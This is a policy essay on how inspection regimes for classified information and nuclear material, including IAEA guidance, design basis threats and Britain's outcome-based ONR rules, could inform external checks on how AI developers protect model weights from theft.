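# Inspecting security for classified information and nuclear material, and what it offers for guarding AI model weights

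## Model weights and the two systems used as precedents

Security inspection means checking from outside whether an organisation protects something secret or dangerous as well as its government requires. Governments have long done this at private companies that hold classified information or nuclear material. Officials write the rules, decide which companies and people may have access, visit the sites and penalise failures. The companies that train the most capable AI models (developers) now hold model weights that foreign states also have reason to steal, and outsiders have few ways to find out how well developers guard them. The systems for classified information and nuclear material are the obvious place to look for methods, although officials designed neither for anything quite like a file of weights.

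### What a thief would take

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. To answer a question, a language model turns the text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed some thirty security and AI experts, singled out the weights because the data, computing power and algorithmic improvements behind a model all end up in them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief may be able to work out from the structure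 of the weights.

Model weights are large files. Developers of closed models do not publish their sizes, but a model that anyone may download gives an idea. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. Either version would fit on portable drives in a coat pocket. A developer can slow theft over a network by capping outgoing traffic. Sending the smaller version would take about 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but 18 days at one megabyte per second. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and bound to obstruct legitimate work.

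Using a model is different from holding its weights. Customers send text to a developer's servers through an interface (an API) and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a security failure in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to access Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, but nobody took any weights.

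The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost all uses of a model, even by the developer's own researchers, require no direct access to its weights. The weights do have to be on the chips that train the model, the chips that serve customers and the chips researchers use to modify it. Access has also been looser than this work requires. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart noted that researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own laptops, a habit she expected to fade.

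Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's systems, the developer cannot get it back. Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for a long time, and the thief can easily make more copies. By 2024, RAND counted one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. A developer can ban abusive customers or quickly add filters on its own service, but not on a copy running on someone else's machines. Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training.

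### Five levels and no examiner

RAND sorted defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted attempts, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The top states can mount more than a hundred of these operations a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

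No one certifies that a developer has reached a given level. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance for security teams and stressed that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer can describe its own precautions, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, but readers have to take the description on trust. Outsiders' estimates are not much more reliable. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but she added that nobody states this publicly and that the estimate was her own.

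A dispute in December 2026 concerned this gap. The Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected, according to Faisal, that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August risk report. Faisal recounts that the company put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside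 the scope of its safeguards, and added that no leading developer could yet stop them.

The outside estimate and the company's own account therefore agree on the main point. The company's admission of weakness is fairly credible because a company has little reason to understate its security, but a claim of strong security would be harder to trust. If a developer announced next year that it had reached SL4, the public would have only the developer's word and the guesses of people who had not seen its systems, and a government without a right of entry would know little more. Developers can hire outside testers, and RAND's lists call for external reviews from SL2 upwards, but the developer normally controls what the testers see and what anyone else learns.

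### Classified information in company hands

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in its defence industry. Contractors need classified information to design aircraft and write software for the government. Officials have formally judged that this information would damage national security if it got out. In January 1993, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12829, which created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP) to govern how contractors protect it. Until then, various federal agencies had each run their own programme, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

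The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the contractors' duties. Its basic principle is that contractors must protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the executive branch's own. The Department of Defense issues the manual with the agreement of the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Each of the five is responsible for the contractors under its own authority, and an office at the National Archives oversees the whole programme. The agency that places a contract adds the security clauses and tells the contractor which information is classified.

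The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most inspections. It acts for the Department of Defense and, by agreement, for 35 other agencies, and GAO reports that it covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, which are company sites that the government has found eligible for access to classified information, along with 5,500 classified computer systems. Some of these sites hold nothing secret because their staff work with classified material elsewhere. An AI developer's office would be similar if its engineers worked on weights that never left a distant data centre.

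The measures RAND lists for SL5, the top level of its scale, include protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence held in special access compartments. A developer aiming for SL5 would therefore be working partly toward a standard that government inspectors already know how to check.

### Nuclear material, and why "the IAEA" misleads

Nuclear security has an international layer that the NISP lacks. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, dealt mainly with material in international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 extended it to material in use, storage and transport within a country, and required states to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations on how states can meet those duties. Each state remains responsible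 for its own nuclear security, makes its own law and appoints its own regulator. Britain's regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In the United States, the NRC licenses and inspects commercial sites, while the Department of Energy oversees the nuclear weapons complex.

Ownership of nuclear material varies more than ownership of classified information. Weapons material belongs to governments, but American companies have been able to own nuclear fuel since 1964 if they hold a licence. The regulator can therefore require companies to protect privately owned fuel as a condition of having it.

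The two systems overlap in places. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy and the NRC grant a "Q" authorisation after a background investigation, and it can give a person access both to Top Secret weapons data and to nuclear material in the two largest quantity categories.

All of this is physical protection, meaning measures against theft and sabotage by people inside or outside a site. The IAEA is famous for a separate activity, safeguards, which checks whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare their results with the state's declarations. Under safeguards the state is the suspect, whereas in physical protection it is the protector against thieves and saboteurs. A country can therefore pass every safeguards inspection with poor fences and inattentive guards, or run a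 secret weapons programme at well-guarded sites.

Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" tend to blur the distinction between safeguards and physical protection. An AI counterpart of safeguards would check whether a country or company was keeping to an agreed limit, such as one on the size of its training runs. Stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights is a matter of physical protection and its digital equivalent. The IAEA has no standing power to inspect physical protection, though it gives advice and sends expert teams when a state invites them. National inspectors are therefore the relevant precedent for guarding weights.

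### Four properties that decide what transfers

An inspection practice depends on certain properties of what it protects. Four of these properties differ enough among classified information, nuclear material and model weights to settle most questions about which practices would also work for weights.

| | Classified information | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | Yes, sometimes from memory | No | Yes, but only by moving a very large file |
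| Who owns it? | Usually the government | A government or a licensed company | The developer |
| Must it be in use all day? | Seldom | In a reactor, yes; in a store, no | Yes, for models that serve customers |
| How many people handle it? | Cleared staff who need it for their work | Vetted staff at a limited number of sites | Experts disagree on how few would do |

The largest difference is that a thief can copy weights without leaving the shortfall that lets an operator discover a theft of plutonium, which the police may then recover. An inspector would therefore learn little from confirming that the weights file is still there, and would have to examine who can read it, how fast data can leave, and what the logs would record. Classified documents can also be copied without anything going missing, but they are a poorer match for weights in another respect. The Code of Federal Regulations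 defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of the information, and nobody gains useful knowledge by looking at a trillion numbers. The harm comes from carrying off the file, which makes weights more like a bulky material. The developer's research ideas are more like a classified document. Thiergart noted that such a secret may amount to a couple of lines of code, and Brundage doubts that most of them are worth trying to protect. Inspections that followed the weights would leave out much of that knowledge.

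The government's leverage over contractors comes from owning the classified information they use. Contractors accept inspection to get access to it, and GAO notes that DCSA can invalidate or revoke a facility's clearance when a review finds certain vulnerabilities. An AI developer, however, makes its weights with its own money. Executive Order 13526, the basis for most classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or has produced for its use. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the legal definition covers "all data" on the design of atomic weapons, regardless of who produced them. Ordinary commercial weights fit neither description, so the NISPOM does not cover them, even at a developer that also holds a classified contract. Nuclear licensing is the closer precedent on this point, and its authority comes from statute.

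Sceptics stress that model weights are in constant use. A warhead can sit in a vault, but RAND assumed that a commercial model must be available online, which rules out the simplest protection, disconnection. Brundage replies that nuclear planners also have to keep weapons ready for use, and that the private keys behind secure internet traffic serve billions of people while remaining well protected. The comparison with keys is encouraging but incomplete, because a key is small enough to fit inside a single tamper-resistant device, while a large model occupies many chips at once. RAND concluded that equivalent devices for AI still needed development. Reactor fuel may be a better comparison, since it is in use day and night without anyone having to touch it, and developers would need roughly the same arrangement for weights. One complication is that a model sends out answers rather than electricity,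 and a rival can train on enough of those answers to imitate the model. Guarding the weights does not prevent this method, known as distillation.

The number of people with access determines how much vetting and monitoring an inspector has to check. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Part of the disagreement is about engineering. If staff use restricted software that lets them run or adjust a model but not copy it, far more people can do their jobs without being able to steal it.

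## Setting the standard of protection under IAEA guidance

Before anyone can inspect a site, someone has to decide how well it should be protected. Governments have developed a shared method for nuclear material over some fifty years, and most of it is public. A state describes the attackers it expects, sorts its material by how much harm a theft could do, and requires stronger protection for more dangerous material. AI developers have no method as settled as this. Its outline would suit them fairly well, but parts of it depend on physical properties of plutonium and uranium that have no equivalent in software.

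### The treaty and the guidance under it

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is binding but general. Its members agreed in 2005 on the amendment covering domestic sites, which took eleven years to enter into force, according to the Stanley Center (2019), a US policy organisation. The amended treaty's twelve fundamental principles require each state, among other things, to have a regulator independent of the bodies promoting nuclear energy, to base its protection on a current evaluation of the threat, and to apply a graded approach, meaning stronger protection for material whose theft would do more harm.

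The practical recommendations are in a separate document, INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA first issued under that reference in 1975. The current edition, Revision 5, is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It is 57 pages long and is also number 13 in the agency's Nuclear Security Series. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), number 27-G in the same series, is a longer guide to implementing the recommendations.

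None of this guidance is legally binding on states. According to the guide's editorial note, "should" marks an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. The recommendations gain legal force through supply agreements and export rules. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, notes that some bilateral agreements prescribe INFCIRC/225 as the standard for any nuclear material supplied under them. American export rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to Revision 5. A country that ignores the recommendations will therefore have trouble buying nuclear material. Governments could set similar conditions for AI without waiting for a treaty. A government that licenses exports of advanced chips, for example, could require a foreign data centre to meet a published standard before it holds an American developer's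 weights.

Revision 5 and its 2018 companion guide are still in force, but the IAEA is preparing Revision 6. Its plan, the *Document Preparation Profile* (2024), schedules expert drafting until February 2027, comments from member states later that year, and publication in the second quarter of 2029. In 2025 the project was at the drafting step, according to a summary of the *Chair's report* (2025), which WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association, posted after a meeting of the IAEA's guidance committee. The topics for new text include computer security, insiders and emerging threats. The IAEA wants to keep the changes small, mostly edits to single sentences and paragraphs, because many national laws refer to the document and states value its stability.

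The review that led to this revision began in 2019, so the process will have taken ten years if it finishes on time. AI developers could not wait that long for a standard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) suggests a partial solution in its advice on Revision 6. The top document would define what protection must achieve and leave technical methods to the lower guides, which the IAEA can update faster. If an AI standard were divided the same way, a rule that no single employee can copy a model's weights might last for years, while a list of approved encryption hardware would need review every few months.

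### Describing the attacker

A state begins with a threat assessment. Its intelligence services, police and regulator pool what they know about the people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site: their motives, numbers, weapons, technical skill and chances of getting inside help. The state uses this assessment to derive a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Revision 5 recommends one for the most dangerous category of material and for sites where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For other material and sites, the state may work directly from the threat assessment.

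The design basis threat is usually narrower than the assessment behind it. Officials leave out attackers they consider implausible and those they think the state itself should deal with. The design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about who pays for protection. American regulations, for instance, do not require a reactor's owner to build in protection against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the job of the armed forces.

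The threat description should always include insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nearly every documented theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved at least one. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 power reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules against working alone in sensitive areas. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers Revision 5's guidance on insiders thin and wants the next edition to call for formal insider programmes.

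### Sorting material by weight

The state next places its material in one of three categories. The main thresholds are these:

| Material, unirradiated | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
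| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

For uranium, only the uranium-235 counts towards the category. A 10 kg block enriched to 50 per cent contains 5 kg of it, so the block falls in Category I. The thresholds are cautious. For safeguards purposes, the IAEA estimates that a first bomb might take about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, but material reaches the top category at a quarter of that amount for plutonium and a fifth for uranium-235. According to an IAEA presentation on the treaty, the convention contains a matching table, so the figures are hard to change.

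A store's category depends on the combined amount of its different materials. American regulations add the grams of uranium-235 to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and a total of 5,000 or more puts the material in the top category. A store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium reaches that category with a total of 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, although either material alone would be in Category II.

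A state may lower the category of spent fuel by one level while the fuel gives off more than one gray of radiation per hour at one metre. At that rate, an unshielded thief would absorb a potentially lethal dose in several hours, though death would follow only days or weeks later. This allowance for "self-protection" looked less safe once planners had to consider attackers who were willing to die, and the IAEA lists that concern among its reasons for producing Revision 5.

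### Protection for each category

Each category adds to the requirements of the one below. Category III material has to be in a limited access area, where the operator controls who comes in, can detect an intruder and can get guards to respond.

Category II material needs to be kept in a protected area, which has a physical barrier with sensors along it and a way to check what set off an alarm. The operator keeps entrances to a minimum, searches people and vehicles, and allows only people it has found trustworthy to move around unescorted. Staff monitor the alarms day and night from a central station, and guards patrol at unpredictable times.

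For Category I material, the operator adds an inner area within the protected one. The operator keeps the material in a strongroom, or somewhere equally hard to break into, when nobody is working on it. People in the inner area are watched constantly, often through a two-person rule, and searched on the way in and out. Exercises, which may include mock attacks, must show at least once a year that the response force would arrive in time.

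Most of these measures have counterparts for weights. An isolated group of servers could serve as the inner area. Software could apply the two-person rule by requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights, and the equivalent of the exit search would be inspecting all data that leaves the network. Deciding which models need all these measures is harder.

### Testing the design against the clock

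The operator then has to show that its defences would stop the attackers in the design basis threat. *Vulnerability Assessments*, an introductory British guide by the National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, sets out the usual procedure. A team of specialists lists what an attacker might want, then walks the site to trace every path to it. For specific attack scenarios, the team compares how long the attackers would need with how long the guards would take to respond. Where it can, it uses government test data for how long each barrier holds. High-consequence sites should test the result further with a tabletop game, a computer simulation or a mock attack. A reviewer who had no part in the work checks the assessment before it goes to the regulator.

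Suppose thieves need one minute to cross the ground inside a fence, three to break through a wall and five to open a vault. An alarm at the fence gives the guards nine minutes to respond, so guards who take seven arrive with two to spare. If the fence sensor fails and the first alarm comes at the vault door, only five minutes remain and the guards arrive too late. The delay from the wall doesn't help in that case, because delay is useful only after detection. Analysts often then multiply the guards' chance of arriving in time by their chance of winning the fight. If those chances are 90 per cent and 80 per cent, the system has a 72 per cent chance of success.

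This arithmetic applies well to model weights. A cap on outgoing traffic provides the delay, and cutting the connection is the response. If a cap made stealing Kimi K3 take 18 days, a security team that noticed the theft on the second day would have ample time to stop it. On a fast connection with no cap, the team would have only minutes and would probably need an automatic cut-off. An evaluator could ask a developer for its traffic limits and response times and check them. But a cap delays only theft over the network, so it would not slow someone who carried the weights out on a drive.

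The British guide calls for a fresh assessment whenever a site undergoes major modification, its material changes category, the design basis threat changes or one of the underlying assumptions no longer holds. Few nuclear sites meet those conditions often, but a developer that trains a new model and builds a new data centre every few months would meet them nearly all the time.

### Who inspects, and who only advises

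The state's own regulator checks that sites meet the standard. It licenses and inspects operators and can punish them. It also writes the binding rules, and the IAEA cannot veto a decision to relax them. In June 2026, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revisions to American security rules that would reduce the burden on industry while "continuing to provide reasonable assurance" of adequate security.

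The IAEA can send a team to review a country's arrangements if the government asks. It has offered this International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) since 1995. The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and more than 60 countries have hosted one, according to the IAEA. The hundredth mission took place in Zambia in 2023, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative put the total at over 100 in February 2026.

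One mission, to Zimbabwe, had a team of seven, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An expert from Côte d'Ivoire led it, and the others came from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States, Zambia and the IAEA's staff. They met officials from the radiation regulator, the president's office, the army, the police and the customs service, and visited two hospitals, a nickel company and a radioactive waste store. Each mission covers one or more of five modules: the national regime, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material, and information and computer security.

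The team compares what it finds with the convention and the IAEA's guidance. It makes recommendations where practice falls short and suggestions where it could be better, and records good practices that other countries might copy. The host can invite a follow-up mission some years later. Switzerland did so after a 2018 mission, and the follow-up team spent 12 days covering all five modules, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The team found significant progress on the earlier findings, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*. The host is not obliged to act on the team's advice, though, and only 22 of the first 100 missions were follow-ups.

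The report goes to the host government in confidence. A few hosts have released edited versions, as Canada did after its 2015 mission, but usually the public learns only that a team came and was broadly encouraging. Missions also take place only at a country's request, so a country with something to hide can avoid one. Requests have been uneven across regions. By the IAEA's count, 60 of the first 100 missions were to Europe and two were to North America.

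An advisory service like this would be of limited use to AI developers. Visiting experts could spread good security habits to countries that are new to hosting large models, much as they do in Zimbabwe. At a leading developer, though, the team would learn how to steal the weights, and many of the best-qualified foreign experts work for governments with an interest in stealing them. Close allies might be able to run such visits among themselves. Because the findings stay confidential, the public would still have to take developers' security on trust.

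### A design basis threat for developers

If developers described their own expected attackers, as they already do to some extent, they would be setting the standard they are judged against. They also lack the information that intelligence agencies have about which foreign services are interested in AI companies and what techniques those services have used elsewhere. The nuclear arrangement suggests that the agencies should supply the threat assessment and a regulator should turn it into a design basis threat, after hearing from developers about cost and feasibility. The convention's requirement that the regulator be independent of those who promote the industry would be hard to meet, because governments that want to protect weights also tend to want their own developers to outcompete rivals.

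Much of the document could be public. American regulations openly list the types of attack that a nuclear site must withstand, including a trained assault force with automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb, help from an insider and a cyberattack. Operators receive the number of attackers and the details of their equipment in restricted documents. Test results can also be partly public. The law requires the regulator to report to Congress, in both classified and unclassified form, on each test of a site's armed response, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

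RAND has already drafted something close to the public half of a threat description for AI. It describes the attackers behind its security levels by their resources. SL4 is meant to protect against roughly a hundred skilled people working for a year with $10 million, and SL5 against about a thousand working for several years with up to $1 billion. Publishing figures like these would help a thief little. A regulator would have to withhold the specific techniques, any unpatched software flaws and whatever would reveal an intelligence source. Each developer would need a few people with security clearances to read the withheld part.

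Setting a standard for weights is difficult mainly because nuclear rules tend to leave the most important attackers to the state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes state-level threats as outside the IAEA's traditional purview, though it thinks recent attacks on nuclear plants have made that position hard to defend. For weights, a design basis threat that excluded foreign intelligence services would leave out the main threat, and one that included their best operations would set a standard that RAND thought nobody could meet in 2024. A workable version would probably require developers to defeat most state operations by themselves and the government to take on part of the rest through warnings, counterintelligence and help with vetting. It would need to specify which threats each side is responsible for, because otherwise each could assume that the other was handling them.

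### What would replace kilograms

Mass is a good measure of plutonium's potential harm because more plutonium brings a thief closer to a bomb, and different people can measure it consistently. The size of a model's weights file doesn't indicate potential harm in the same way. The closest substitute is the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows before training begins and an inspector can check against records. However, it only roughly indicates what the finished model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Tests of dangerous abilities measure potential harm more directly but are much harder to standardise.

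A draft revision of the IAEA's guide to protecting sensitive information, such as a site's security plans, bases the level of protection on the damage that disclosure could do, rather than on a quantity of material (IAEA, 2025). Model weights are also information, so a regulator could reasonably start from the same principle.

Suppose it defined Category I as any model that, with its safeguards stripped out, would give a thief serious new help in killing large numbers of people or breaking into critical systems. Category II would cover models without such abilities that are still more than six months ahead of anything available for free download, and Category III those with a smaller lead. A model no better than the free ones would need no special protection. Three hypothetical models might then come out as follows:

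| Model | What the regulator learns | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, an unreleased flagship | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without help | I |
| Birch, a chatbot with millions of users | No dangerous abilities beyond those of free models, but nine months ahead of them overall | II |
| Cedar, a 30-gigabyte model trained on Alder's answers to security questions | Tiny training run, but nearly as good as Alder at attacking software | III by computing power, I by testing |

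Alder's level of protection is easy to choose. It belongs on isolated servers, with yearly attack exercises and two people approving every copy. Only its developers use it, so these restrictions would inconvenience relatively few people.

Birch's category will change over time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, whereas Birch's lead might shrink below six months by the spring and vanish by the following winter, when its developer could reasonably ask to drop the extra guards. A category can also rise without any change to the weights. If researchers found that connecting Birch to new software tools made it much better at biology, Birch would belong in Category I, even though the regulator had put it in Category II, and so would every copy then running in ordinary data centres.

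The analogy with weight fails for Cedar. A small amount of plutonium is easier to steal than a large one but less useful to the thief, whereas Cedar is easier to steal than Alder and nearly as dangerous. Even under a cap of one megabyte per second, a thief could copy it in a little over eight hours. A regulator that set protection by computing power would give Cedar the weakest protection, even though it needs the most.

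Test results, however, depend on how hard the tester tries, and a developer that would save money in a lower category has a reason not to try hard. The regulator could run the tests itself. Or it could put any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or on a Category I model's answers, in Category I until the developer proved that it belonged in a lower one. The second approach would have put Cedar in Category I. It would also settle how to protect the weights during training, when they are already worth stealing but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

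The rules for adding and dividing material would also need rewriting for model weights. Two stores of plutonium can together cross a threshold that neither reaches alone, but two mediocre models do not add up to a dangerous one. Splitting protects weights better than nuclear material, because a thief who gets half of a model's layers does not have half of a working model. Encryption could justify a lower category for a stored copy, as radiation does for spent fuel, provided the key is kept elsewhere. A copy serving customers has its key nearby, so this allowance would help most with backups and least with models in constant use.

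## Requiring outcomes instead of prescribing measures in UK nuclear security

After deciding how dangerous an operator's material is, a regulator can set the operator's duties in two ways. It can prescribe measures, such as a fence of a certain height or a new password every ninety days, and have inspectors check each one. Or it can require an outcome, such as armed police reaching the store before an intruder can open it, and leave the operator to choose measures and show that they work. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, switched from prescribing measures to requiring outcomes in March 2017. ONR describes its framework as the world's first of this kind for nuclear security. Anyone drafting security rules for AI developers would face the same choice.

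### What changed in March 2017

The law stayed the same, so under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 every civil nuclear site must still have a security plan that ONR has approved, and the organisation legally responsible for the site (the dutyholder) must comply with it. According to ONR's *Nuclear Security Inspections* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, companies that hold sensitive nuclear information away from a nuclear site need no approved plan, but they must take whatever measures are necessary to minimise the risk of loss, theft or unauthorised access. The same duty covers software for enriching uranium. British law therefore already makes private companies responsible for guarding one dangerous kind of software, without listing the measures they must take.

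ONR replaced its guidance on what a security plan should contain. The old guidance, the National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards, specified security arrangements for sites, staff, information and transport. The new Security Assessment Principles describe what a dutyholder's arrangements should achieve. RPC's *New internal guidance* (2017), an opinion by the committee that checks official estimates of what regulation costs business, reports that the change could affect 299 businesses. ONR assumed that 49 of them would rewrite their plans, spending about 600 hours each, half of which they would have spent on routine revisions anyway. Nobody quantified the benefits, but ONR calculated how much time businesses would have to save to cover the cost, and the businesses it consulted thought they could save that much.

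The main argument for the change was that a company that designs its own protection has to answer for the design, whereas one that follows a list can blame the list when something goes wrong. In the foreword to ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), which dates from the first edition, the chief nuclear inspector added that companies could respond to new threats more flexibly and fit security around their business. The inspector also wrote that ONR could move away from prescription because dutyholders had become much better at managing security since formal regulation began in 2003. Detailed rules had been in place for some fourteen years before the change.

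### Outcomes and postures

The principles fall under ten headings. Five cover the organisation's leadership, culture, staff performance and suppliers, and how reliable its arrangements are. The other five cover protection itself, including fences, computer networks, vetting, policing and emergency response.

To determine how strong its protection must be, a dutyholder first categorises its site for theft and for sabotage, and sorts its information and technology by the harm that a compromise would cause. ONR's tables then match each category to a required outcome and an "indicative posture". The outcome is the effect that the whole security system must have on an attacker. The posture describes the typical qualities of a system that could produce this effect. A dutyholder may depart from the posture if it shows convincingly that another design achieves the outcome.

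Suppose the required outcome is that thieves must not get into a store before the police arrive, and the posture describes several barriers around it. A site with one vault door that takes an hour to break through could argue that it does not need a second barrier. A rule requiring two doors would make the site buy the second one anyway.

The real tables are in annexes that ONR gives only to people with a need to know, so the public cannot read the outcomes that British nuclear sites have to achieve. ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* (2025) does include a sample entry for a storage area. The entry lists the required effects, including delay, detection and protection against insiders, and gives each a posture called "routine". The dutyholder records beside each effect whether it complies.

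Staff vetting is still prescribed. The government sets the minimum background checks, and ONR's annexes set the clearance levels, so a dutyholder cannot argue that good locks make up for unvetted employees.

### Writing a plan

ONR's guide suggests opening the plan with a security case. This describes the site, what an attacker might want there, the attackers in the design basis threat, and the outcome that the site must achieve. The main part of the plan then covers the ten principles in turn. For each, the dutyholder makes a claim about its security, explains why the claim is true, and cites evidence for that argument. Nuclear safety engineers had used this method for some time before ONR applied it to security.

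Take a hypothetical fuel company that keeps 3,000 sensitive drawings on its own server. Its entry on information security might look like this, with the inspector's later checks added at the end:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | We keep the drawings confidential and accurate, and available to the people who need them. |
| Argument | The server has no internet connection. Forty engineers can read the drawings, but none can copy them to a portable drive. An authorised outside tester attacks the system every year, and we repair serious faults within 30 days. |
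| Evidence | Network diagram, list of accounts, drive-blocking settings, the latest test report, repair log |
| Inspector's checks | Try to copy a dummy file to a drive. Pick six accounts and ask whether their holders still need access. Trace two faults from the test report to their repair. |

An assessor at ONR would look for gaps between the claim and the evidence. Here the company has left out its nightly backup, which might sit on a machine with an internet connection. If the tester attacked only the main server, a clean test report does little to support the claim. The company could move the backup before submitting the plan, or record the gap in its security improvement schedule and explain how it will protect the backup in the meantime. The schedule is an annex that lists planned changes with deadlines, and once ONR approves the plan, it can hold the company to them.

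Under the principles, dutyholders should also point out where a plan is optimistic or uncertain, and have it reviewed by people who did not write it. These precautions are sensible because a company arguing for its own security has reason to leave out what it is unsure of. ONR warns that tight budgets, commercial pressure and incentive schemes can cause poor plans.

### Approval and inspection

ONR assesses plans by sampling, not by reviewing every one in full. It decides how much to sample based partly on its confidence in the dutyholder's leadership and process for producing plans. It also considers the risks at the site and any recent incidents there.

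Guides on each subject suggest questions for assessors. ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) suggests asking whether business leaders own the risks or have left them to the technology staff, and whether the people responsible have conflicting goals such as cutting costs. Assessors should judge whether the dutyholder achieves the outcome, whatever method it uses. ONR's *Security Governance and Leadership* (2025) calls for board members who can interpret security information, and for an internal watchdog that is independent of line managers and keeps senior support even when it reports bad news.

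After a plan is approved, inspectors compare the site with it. They often ask for documents beforehand and tell the dutyholder which staff they will need to see. On site they may review incident records, unresolved problems and overdue items in the improvement schedule. Because ONR assesses plans by sampling, an inspector may find part of an approved plan that nobody at ONR has assessed, and can then judge whether it is good enough. Dutyholders must also show in exercises that they can handle the attacks in the design basis threat. Inspectors need not accept the dutyholder's criteria for success, and can require it to repeat all or part of an exercise that it performed poorly.

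A security plan has to change along with the site. A dutyholder can agree a method with ONR for ranking changes by their importance to security, after which only the most important changes need ONR's approval. Without such a method, the dutyholder must submit every amendment to ONR.

### Two favourable reviews

The government reviewed ONR between August 2021 and March 2022. *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), published by BEIS, the business and energy department of the time, drew on documents and on interviews with more than 40 outsiders. It found that ONR had a good record of making sure the industry operated securely, and that people in Britain and abroad saw it as a strong example of regulation by principles. It also found that ONR's separate functions sometimes worked in isolation from each other. The review covered everything ONR does, including reactor safety and transport, so it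 is only indirect evidence about the change in security rules.

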